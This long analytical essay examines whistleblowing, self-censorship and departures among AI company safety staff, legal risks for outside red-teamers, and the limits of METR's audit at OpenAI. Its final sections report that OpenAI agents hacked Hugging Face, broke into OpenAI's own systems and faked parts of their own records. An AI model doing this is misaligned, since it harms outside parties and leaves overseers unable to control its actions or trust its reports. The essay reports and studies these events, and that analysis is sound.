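The safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had opposed the planned release of AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The company accused her of sex discrimination, which she called "absolutely false." The accusation did not involve information or outside contacts, so a colleague would need to know about a personnel complaint to judge who was right, and companies usually keep those confidential.

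Much of the suspicion rests on timing, since she lost her job within weeks of objecting to the launch. Timing is weaker evidence for safety staff than for most employees because objecting is part of their work. If a safety executive makes one serious objection every two months, a dismissal on a random day has about a 50 per cent chance of falling within a month after an objection. Colleagues who judge by timing alone will sometimes see retaliation where there was none. A company that did retaliate could also claim that the timing was a coincidence.

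The timing of a dismissal also matters in a lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. In a complaint he filed in a California court in June 2026, he says that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safety measures he asked for and abruptly dismissed him in September 2025, just before Kim was to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to requests for comment, so the published account is only Kim's.

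Kim claims that he repeatedly warned xAI that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" it would commit unlawful acts, from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. This claim ties his safety concerns to lawbreaking, which whistleblower statutes cover more often than general worries about safety. An engineer who had warned only that a model was unpredictable might find it harder to bring such a case. Dismissal did not end Kim's career in the field, and he has since become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

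In 2024, Microsoft employee Shane Jones warned internally, and then told regulators and the public, that the company's AI image generator could produce violent and harmful pictures. Microsoft later changed the product. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports concerned AI company staff, lists Jones in its collection of cases as still working at Microsoft. AIWI did not ask Microsoft for its account. His case shows that an employee can go public and keep their job, although his assignments or chances of promotion may still have suffered.

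The collection holds 22 cases from seven companies, six with named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous. AIWI chose them from more than 70 it had found, and concluded that outcomes for whistleblowers "are not universally negative." Many of the whistleblowers founded nonprofits or kept working in the field. The collection includes only people who spoke up, and it probably leans towards their side because AIWI invited them to review and endorse their case studies but did not contact the companies.

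Six of the 16 anonymous cases concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. Readers cannot use these counts to rank companies by how they treat their staff, because a company with more employees, more press attention or less fearful staff will also have more cases.

### Tracing leaks

In one of the anonymous cases, AIWI reports that OpenAI built a custom tool for finding leakers, which uses internal Slack messages and email to identify which employees had access to leaked information. The account comes from public reports, and AIWI did not ask OpenAI to confirm it. AI companies need to investigate leaks to protect legitimate secrets, including security flaws that an attacker could use.

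When investigators look for a leaker by checking who opened a document, they also find people who didn't leak it. If 40 people opened a file and one of them passed it to a journalist, the search returns 39 innocent people, each of whom would have been safer not opening it. A cautious researcher may therefore leave discussion channels she doesn't need and stop reading about other teams' tests. She then has fewer chances to notice a fault, so she may never form a concern that she could report or withhold. Counting reports, or surveying staff about concerns they kept to themselves, would not detect this loss.

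Wang's account shows how access can become dangerous without any leak. She says that OpenAI's IT staff failed to remove her access to an executive's mail, that messages from both inboxes appeared together, and that she could not remove the access herself. If colleagues believe her, they will want less access to other people's information. OpenAI may consider that good security practice, and it might be right, but it would hinder work such as incident investigation, which requires people to read widely.

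A tracing tool can also discourage disclosures that a company has promised to allow. OpenAI's written policy recognises the right of staff to report to government agencies and bars retaliation against those who do. An employee who knows a tool can search her messages may doubt that the company would use it only to investigate leaks to the press. OpenAI could ease that doubt by stating which investigations may use the tool and who has to approve each search.

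### What surveys of AI company staff have found

AIWI has also asked staff directly. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview, its founder Karl Koch described conversations with about 170 governance researchers and some company insiders, followed by a survey of people working at leading AI companies. AIWI sent out a separate survey link for each company through its own network, and later added a public call. Respondents gave no names. The survey was still running when Koch described these results:

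| Finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Little or no confidence that government would understand a concern or act on it | 100% |
| Could not name any organisation that supports whistleblowers | Over 90% |
| Did not know of, or could not find, a whistleblowing policy their company says it has | 55% |
| Low confidence in their own ability to judge how serious a risk is | About half |

Koch gave percentages without saying how many people had answered, so a figure such as 100 per cent is hard to interpret. If ten randomly chosen employees all agree, up to 26 per cent of the workforce could still disagree, at 95 per cent confidence. With 100 employees, that limit falls to 3 per cent. The respondents were also not a random sample. People who got the survey link through a whistleblower group's network had probably thought more about whistleblowing than their colleagues had, and the most frightened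 people may not have dared to open it. AIWI also campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and a finding that few employees know about those policies supports its campaign.

The answers contain more evidence of ignorance and doubt than of fear. An employee who can't find her company's policy may stay silent because she doesn't know whom to tell, and one who distrusts the government may see no point in reporting to it. Some respondents were unsure whether they were allowed to take a concern to the board. Better information might help all of these people, even without new protection from dismissal.

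Fear does appear in the comments, which Koch reworded before sharing. One respondent expected that official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." Many of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed had similar worries. A company could truthfully report that it had never dismissed anyone for raising a concern and still have staff who kept concerns to themselves because they feared subtler consequences.

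AIWI has since opened a second survey with Coventry University, for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers concerns they could raise, barriers to speaking up, how concerns are evaluated and which channels people would use. AIWI has promised a report, but it still invites responses on the survey page and has posted no results there.

In the new survey, AIWI checks more carefully that respondents really work at these companies. It uses separate entry points for different kinds of recruitment, asks questions that only an insider could answer, and plans to remove responses that contradict themselves. These checks conflict somewhat with the promise of anonymity. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" on the survey page, but says further down that its team monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This may mean something harmless,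 such as how long an answer took. A frightened employee who reads the whole page may still decide not to respond, and the survey would then miss the kind of person whose answers are most needed.

Respondents may also leave out any answer, including their employer's name. This protects them but makes it harder to compare companies, though AIWI says it does not intend to make such comparisons. If the first report gives the number of answers to each question and separates people who came through AIWI's network from those who answered the public call, readers can at least see whether the two groups differ.

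### Self-censorship in messages, findings and publications

A safety researcher who raises a concern may phone a colleague instead of writing to him, because a message can turn up in a leak investigation or a lawsuit. This protects her in the short run but may hurt her later, because a spoken complaint leaves no written record she can use as evidence. Koch described a Google employee who lost his job after raising concerns about research misconduct and then sued. Google tried and failed to have the case thrown out, then settled, which is not an admission that the dismissal was unlawful. According to Koch, the employee was lucky to have used certain words in his internal emails, probably including "fraud", because they helped show that he had reason to suspect a crime.

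Evaluators can also soften their findings because they are uncertain. About half of AIWI's respondents had low confidence in their own judgement of risks, and one worried about turning minor issues into major crises. An evaluator with that worry might write "further testing recommended" where a more confident colleague would write "do not release." This is honest caution if she doubts the result, but self-censorship if she believes it and softens her wording because she fears the reaction, and a reader of the report can't tell which happened.

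Unpublished research is even harder to detect. In 2025, people close to OpenAI told WIRED anonymously that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative effects on the economy and preferred positive findings, according to Windows Central. AIWI goes further in its case collection, writing that OpenAI "suppressed" such research, while an outside economist described the work it did publish as self-promotional. The milder claim is safer because the sources were anonymous and AIWI did not ask OpenAI for its side. A company may also reject a negative study because it is weak. Someone would have to compare the rejected drafts with the published papers to determine whether the positive ones had met the same standard.

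Two people who left OpenAI had made related complaints under their own names the year before. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher who refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's (2024) request for comment. Two months later Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on preparing for AGI, left after more than six years. Fortune (2024) reports that he said the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research.

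Self-censorship, as opposed to censorship by the company, starts when researchers stop proposing papers that they expect managers to reject. This can raise the company's approval rate. For example, a team might submit 20 papers in one year, ten of them awkward for the company. Managers approve four of the awkward papers and all ten of the others, an approval rate of 70 per cent. The next year the researchers submit ten other papers and only three awkward ones, which they are sure will pass, and managers approve all 13. The approval rate has risen to 100 per cent, but the number of awkward papers reaching the public has fallen from four to three. To find this kind of loss, a company would have to ask its researchers privately which projects they had dropped and why.

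### More than a thousand signatures

Many AI company employees also appear willing to speak publicly. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for this idea. Korbak and colleagues counted 394 signers at OpenAI.

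The letter also complicates the claim that OpenAI dismissed Wang and her colleagues for being outspoken. If the company had wanted to punish support for a slowdown, it could have punished any of the 394 signers, and the reasons it gave for dismissing three researchers in October were unrelated to the letter. This doesn't rule out retaliation over something else. Punishing hundreds of signers would also be harder than dismissing three people, whom the company could replace.

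Signing carried less personal risk than much of what overseers have to do. The signers acted together, which made each of them harder to single out. They asked for an industry-wide change and did not need to reveal a confidential test result or accuse a manager by name. By September some executives at the top AI companies were also calling for a slowdown, which suggests that management was not united against the demand. An evaluator who tells METR that her own team skipped a test has none of these advantages. An evaluator could therefore sign the letter without much worry and still not report a skipped test.

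The letter was signed more than two months before the dismissals, so the signatures don't show how staff felt afterwards. A second letter on a similar subject would give better evidence. If far fewer safety researchers at OpenAI signed it, while the number of signatures from its other staff and from rival companies stayed about the same, the October dismissals would be a likely reason. If as many safety researchers signed as before, that would count against a broad chilling effect, although people could still be avoiding the outside contacts that Korbak and Balesni say led to their dismissal.

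## Leaving without speaking

An overseer with another job offer may prefer leaving to arguing. Suppose that speaking up carries a 5 per cent risk of costing an evaluator $2 million and has a 10 per cent chance of success, as in the earlier examples, and that fixing the fault is worth $400,000 to her. On average, speaking up would cost her $100,000 and gain her $40,000, a net loss of $60,000. Staying silent would trouble her conscience, and she would pay $50,000 to avoid that. A rival company offers her the same salary, and moving there would cost her $30,000 in unvested equity. She therefore loses least by leaving, and she has no reason to explain why she left, because an explanation could put the $2 million at risk.

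Her old team is then less likely to object to anything. In a team of ten evaluators, four might each have a 50 per cent chance of objecting to a bad release, and the other six a 5 per cent chance each. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one objects is 95 per cent. If three of the four outspoken evaluators leave, it falls to 63 per cent, and hiring three cautious replacements raises it only to 68 per cent. The remaining outspoken evaluator might speak up more often once she knows that nobody else will, or she might feel isolated and stop. Outsiders see that three people changed jobs, but not that the team has become less likely to object.

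### The OpenAI exit agreements

In the example, the evaluator keeps quiet because of what she could lose. Until May 2024, OpenAI included the threat of such a loss in its exit paperwork. The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the terms in Vox, and Willison (2024) reproduces the central passage of her report.

The agreement barred people for life from criticising OpenAI. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes a clause against "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A true statement can be disparaging, so a former evaluator who accurately described poor testing might have broken the agreement.

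Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which for many was probably worth millions of dollars. The agreement also forbade signers to acknowledge that it existed, so a former employee who signed could not tell a journalist why she would not talk, or tell current staff what they would face when they left.

Departing employees had little time to decide whether to sign. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a second Vox report, which found that in two cases the documents expired after seven days. Most signed. One who refused and looked for a lawyer got a different warning, that OpenAI could stop him from selling his equity. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so he might have held valuable equity that he could not turn into cash.

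Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Altman and other executives had apparently signed documents containing such provisions. Executives sign many papers they have not read closely, so the signatures show only that he could have known. The threat could have worked even if OpenAI never took back anyone's equity, because a company doesn't have to carry out such a threat if everyone signs and keeps quiet.

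Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He risked losing equity worth nearly $2 million, which The Decoder reported was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Even after refusing, he was not completely free to speak, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined.

OpenAI backed down on 23 May, six days after the first Vox report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes a message telling former employees that the company would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. OpenAI also said it would remove the clause from its exit paperwork and release former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". That exception probably mattered most for senior people, who are better able to negotiate a promise that the company won't criticise them either.

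Outsiders still could not tell who was free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted only seven people who had publicly said the terms did not apply to them. Others may have been free but not announced it. That July, anonymous whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to act against OpenAI's agreements. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* quotes Senator Chuck Grassley, who said the company's policies "appear to cast a chilling effect" on the right to speak up.

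### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's reversal, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits.
2. Companies would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
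3. Companies would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns publicly, provided they protected trade secrets.
4. Companies would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

On the last of these, the signers wanted staff to remain free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process existed. They accepted that, once it did, people should try it first.

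Five of the thirteen signers still worked at an AI company. Four of them, all at OpenAI, withheld their names, while the fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his. Of the eight who had already left, only two withheld their names. The group is too small to measure anything precisely, but the difference is what one would expect if leaving made it safer to speak.

### What has changed since 2024

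OpenAI had largely conceded the demand about non-disparagement before the letter appeared. Jacob Coxon's case is some evidence that practice has changed too. He worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, before resigning publicly in September 2026. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he still held OpenAI equity when he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Under the terms that Vox exposed, he could have lost all of that equity for the accusation. However, his exit papers are not public, and his case does not show what less outspoken former employees believe they are allowed to say.

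A stock market listing would also reduce a company's power over former staff, because they could eventually sell their shares without its permission. OpenAI was preparing for a listing in 2026.

The demand for an anonymous route to independent experts has been harder to meet. For example, OpenAI employees who are not on the approved list still cannot confidentially raise a concern with Apollo Research's assessors. A promise not to punish last-resort disclosures also would not prevent disputes such as the one over the October 2026 dismissals.

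### Leaving in public

Some people have given a warning when they resigned. Jan Leike co-led Superalignment, OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The Decoder noted that it was unclear whether the exit terms applied to him, so outsiders could not tell how much he was risking.

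Miles Brundage left OpenAI that October on much friendlier terms, despite his complaint about limits on publishing. He thanked Altman for comments on a draft of his farewell post. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models for his later work. Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or the appearance of it. Even a generous offer like this can make a former employee careful about what he says, since the company can withdraw it without taking back anything he has already earned.

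Coxon's resignation reached far more people than earlier ones. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the audiences for three resignation posts.

| Who left | Company and date | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |

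Coxon was less senior than Leike, and his message was not new. Lichtenberg points out that the public had turned against data centres by then, and the July letter on slowing development had already appeared. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning or a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right. Cascades also make it hard for someone considering resigning in protest to predict whether anyone will notice.

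Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. This made his warning more credible, because he could no longer profit from exaggerating the power of the company's technology. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that the race would lead it to do so later. He had worked on research into training models rather than on checking them, and he used his post more to warn about the industry's direction than to report a particular fault.

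The resignation prompted several people who stayed at Anthropic to speak up under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent AI, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." These colleagues may already have felt free to speak, since Anthropic's leaders had also talked openly about such risks.

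Dozens of members of Congress called for action within days, but the Republican leaders of the House showed no urgency, and the calls produced little at first. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that one senior Democrat said Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage a speaker's credibility. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that, days after the resignation, Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down. The July letter and the summer's security incidents had already pushed them in that direction, so Coxon's resignation was not the only cause.

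On 5 October Coxon testified voluntarily before the New York City Council. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified under subpoena. Stan (2026), in *More likely than not that humanity loses control*, reports that Coxon warned the council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Turner said he had first tried to change things from inside by sending Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures for a deal with the Pentagon. By his account, Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals.

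The hearing also made companies answer in public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend after the council speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Representatives of those three companies and Meta could not give a figure for the worst-case risk.

### Departures and reorganisations at OpenAI

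Many more people have left OpenAI's safety teams than have explained why. Meyer reports that around half of the company's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024. OpenAI has also repeatedly reorganised its safety work. The Next Web describes most of these changes in *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* and in its article on the Preparedness team, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

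| Date | What OpenAI did | What happened to the team's leaders |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Dissolved Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned |
| October 2024 | Dissolved AGI Readiness and moved its staff to other teams | Miles Brundage resigned |
| February 2026 | Dissolved Mission Alignment after 16 months | Joshua Achiam became "chief futurist" and later left |
| July 2026 | Put safety and research under one vice-president | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, left |
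| July 2026 | Split Preparedness work among existing teams | Dylan Scandinaro moved to work on self-improving AI |

The last entry is in dispute. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing its own story. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

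Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but they disagree about whether that amounts to disbanding the team. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had argued for the wider July merger, saying it would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. Critics replied that people who report to a research leader have less power to delay a product. In early August OpenAI slowed its next model because of the model's hacking abilities, so the reorganisation had not removed all restraint. It could still have made it harder for individuals to object, but an organisation chart can't show whether it did.

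Counts of departures are even weaker evidence of motive. Suppose two companies each lose 12 of their 40 safety staff in a year. At one, all 12 leave for better pay. At the other, six leave because managers ignored their warnings, but they tell nobody why. Both companies report 30 per cent turnover. A single departure can also have several causes. Brundage said he wanted more independence, but Meyer suggests that he may also have minded losing parts of his job to newer senior staff.

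Comparing turnover among safety staff with turnover elsewhere in the same company would be useful. Business Insider counted 12 executives who left OpenAI in about the first eight months of 2026. One left to start something new and another stepped down because of illness, so departures were common outside safety too. Low turnover doesn't prove that employees are content, because worried employees may stay until their equity vests, particularly if the company is about to list its shares. Once former employees' money was safe, an independent interviewer could ask them why they left, though some would still worry about a reference or their next job.

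### Does easy exit weaken voice?

Hirschman thought that people who can leave easily have less reason to complain. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which faced competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about bad service switched to road transport instead of fighting for better trains, so the railway lost the people most likely to force it to improve.

The evaluator at the start of this section behaves the same way. If new protections cut her risk of retaliation from 5 to 4 per cent, the net cost of speaking would fall to $40,000. Without another job offer, she would now speak, because silence costs her $50,000. With the offer, she would still leave, at a cost of $30,000. But if retaliation could no longer affect her vested equity and would cost her only $200,000, a 5 per cent risk would come to $10,000, well below the $40,000 she expects to gain, so she would speak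 even with the offer. Being able to leave easily therefore makes her less likely to speak mainly when her employer can threaten something she cannot replace by changing jobs.

Hirschman also saw that people cannot fully leave an organisation whose actions affect everyone. A researcher who leaves an AI company, for example, still faces any danger from its models. He expected some such people to resign in protest and fight from outside, as Kokotajlo, Turner and Coxon did. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign helped to change OpenAI's contracts, which is more than most internal complaints achieve. But these cases are a poor guide to how often exit works as a warning, because they exclude people who left quietly.

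An overseer who leaves one company may continue working in the field at another. Leike joined Anthropic and could go on doing safety research there, but he could no longer object at OpenAI's meetings or examine its unreleased models. Someone who leaves with evidence of a particular fault may be free to say that her old employer is reckless but unable to publish the test result that would prove it.

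## Outside red-teamers and auditors who depend on the companies they test

An independent red-teamer uses an ordinary customer account to try to make an AI model misbehave. She doesn't work for the company that built the model, so the company can't take away her salary or equity, but it can close her account or sue her. A promise not to sue would help her but do little for an auditor whom the company has invited in, because he has much less reason to fear a lawsuit. He sees records that no customer can see, but he may soften his report because he wants the company to invite him back.

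### Testing without permission

In early 2024, the terms of service for most leading AI models forbade much of what red-teamers do, including "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Companies wrote these terms to deter misuse but did not say clearly when research was exempt. Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies that March and found evidence of a way to appeal a suspension at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

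They also knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during research in the public interest, Midjourney most often. The paper leaves out most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't tell how many suspensions there were or whether the companies had good grounds. It does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its 23 authors. He found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Midjourney gave no refunds, so suspensions can soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and blocks on bank cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

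Lost access usually matters more than lost money. A researcher with four projects on the same model could lose access for all four if she attacks its safeguards for one. Longpre and colleagues report that many researchers waited to see what happened to those who went first. Some chose milder subjects, such as text instead of disturbing images, or showed their results only to close contacts. These observations come from informal conversations among Longpre and colleagues and people they worked with, which they acknowledge leave out anyone the risk had deterred entirely. They cite one report that does include such people, a 2023 Ars Technica article in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying the social network X for fear that Elon Musk might sue them.

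Two American laws make a lawsuit over AI testing conceivable. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get round technical locks on copyrighted works. It is unclear whether a cleverly worded request to a chatbot breaks either law. Unclear rules with large penalties lead cautious people to stay well inside the limit, as in Calfee and Craswell's model.

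When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products. The Decoder reports that OpenAI complained of tens of thousands of attempts and of "deceptive prompts" that broke its terms of service. OpenAI was defending itself and did not sue a safety researcher, but a red-teamer who also writes thousands of deceptive prompts could reasonably wonder whether the company would call her work hacking if her findings embarrassed it.

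### Safe harbours and impostors

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the testing as authorised and waive any terms of service that forbade it. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid other people's data. Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal, and reinstate anyone it had suspended by mistake.

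At the time, Meta and Anthropic promised some protection for security research but reserved the "sole discretion" to judge whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Testers who found something embarrassing to the company would have needed protection most, yet they would have had to rely on that company's judgement. Longpre and colleagues therefore wanted someone other than the company to decide.

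Even a company's well-written promise cannot prevent a criminal prosecution. In some places, for example, it is a crime to generate certain images, whatever the purpose. Governments would have to protect researchers from that risk. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but AI safety research covers much more than security.

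One objection is that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what people did rather than who they claimed to be. Someone who extracted instructions for a weapon and never reported the flaw would have broken the conditions and could still be sued. This is a good answer for lawsuits, because a court can review all of a person's conduct afterwards.

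It is less convincing for account suspensions, because a company may have to act while the user is still extracting the instructions. Impostors could also outnumber researchers. Suppose a company suspends 1,000 accounts for jailbreaking, five of them belong to researchers, and all 1,000 users appeal, claiming to be researchers. Reviewers who accepted every true claim and 2 per cent of the false ones would reinstate five researchers and about 20 impostors.

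Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, which would screen out most impostors. Each organisation would answer for any misuse by the people it approves. That is a sensible incentive, but it could shift the chilling effect to the approving organisations. A university may turn down the most alarming projects to avoid blame, and those are sometimes the most useful.

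### What companies and officials have changed since

OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and extended its legal safe harbour to "academic model safety research". Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing" of its models, though without an explicit legal promise, according to a summary of the paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It was unclear exactly which activities either company had protected.

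In August 2024 Anthropic began offering rewards of up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many subjects, at first only to researchers it had invited. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other organisations, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research that its clients can adopt. Schemes like these help people who want to test what a company wants tested, but a researcher with a different question, such as whether a model copies artists' work, may still have no protection.

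In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress, who rules on such requests every three years, refused a petition for an exemption from Section 1201 of US copyright law that would have let researchers study bias in generative AI. The Register of Copyrights had advised that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, and that an exemption from copyright law would not solve them. If she was right, account suspensions are a bigger obstacle than copyright lawsuits, and a promise not to sue would not stop companies from suspending researchers' accounts.

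By January 2026 safe harbours were still far from standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* listed them among the steps that policymakers and developers had yet to take. It recommended that safe harbours cover only people who follow established good practice, so that a careless tester who causes harm remains liable.

Safe harbours also do little for red-teamers who work inside companies or on contract. These red-teamers already have permission to test, but may be unable to get anyone to act on the results. Ren, Cheon and Li, who conducted 17 interviews in China, drew attention to organisational resistance and inertia, and to the low standing of some red-teamers.

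### Subpoenas to nonprofit critics

A company can also put legal pressure on critics who have never tested its models. AIWI counts OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics among its examples of companies deterring disclosure. AIWI did not ask OpenAI for its side. OpenAI issued the subpoenas in 2025 as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, who was suing to stop the company from changing its corporate structure. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding groups that had taken Musk's side and whether they were coordinating with him.

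It is normal in a lawsuit to ask who funds an opponent's allies. However, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, said that the subpoena Encode received also demanded private messages about a California AI safety bill. He denied that Musk had funded Encode. That demand is harder to explain as an interest in funding, though OpenAI may have suspected that Musk was behind the lobbying too.

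A subpoena can have a chilling effect whatever its motive, because the recipient has to pay a lawyer and may have to hand over conversations with people who expected privacy. A former employee who had confided in Encode would have had reason to worry. Dissent can also feel risky inside a company. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, criticised the subpoenas in public and said that doing so might endanger his career, though he kept his job at the time.

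### METR's six days at OpenAI

Invited auditors seldom describe how much they depend on the company they audit, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) does so openly. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done and why.

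The company first agreed to a visit of about two days and later invited the investigators back twice. On the third visit, it gave them many more transcripts, which record what an agent did and how it reasoned.

| Visit | Transcripts available by the end | How complete METR thought they were |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | A minority of the activity in the attack; OpenAI later estimated about 30 per cent |
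| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages |

During the second visit, METR tried to trace 15 of the agents' messages about the attack, and at first found the senders of only three in its transcripts. During the third visit, it learned that some agents had faked parts of their own records. A report written after the original two days would have missed this. OpenAI deserves credit, as METR says, for giving METR more access to its files when METR found gaps. OpenAI could also have refused, and the public would then have had a much weaker report.

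METR could not query the research model that made up about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. METR also could not search the company's systems directly and had to ask for data. For some points it relied on OpenAI's word, for example that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and 6 July. It did speak to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

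### Who decided what METR could ask

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test had encouraged the agents to misbehave. The seven questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had investigated it. METR had wanted investigators to look into training, and according to The Decoder, it has called for the power to search a company's training data for similar incidents and for experiments that remove parts of the data to see how behaviour changes.

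OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing The New York Times, wrote to the company that it had "dictated the terms of the audit" and allowed data on only a single week. The permitted period was 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts METR read dated from 7 July or later, so the complaint about the data was nearly accurate. OpenAI said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then, and METR's evidence supports this. But agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and METR could not examine those break-ins.

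OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the METR and Redwood assessment informed the company's own analysis. But METR did not see the report before publication, and its agreement did not cover checking the report's claims. A reader who knows only that outside experts were involved might assume they had approved the company's account.

### Who could edit the report

OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work in a general way, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. METR's private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some background on how its research model had been trained and used. METR was allowed to tell readers whether OpenAI had cut anything important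 without acknowledgement, and it said that OpenAI had not.

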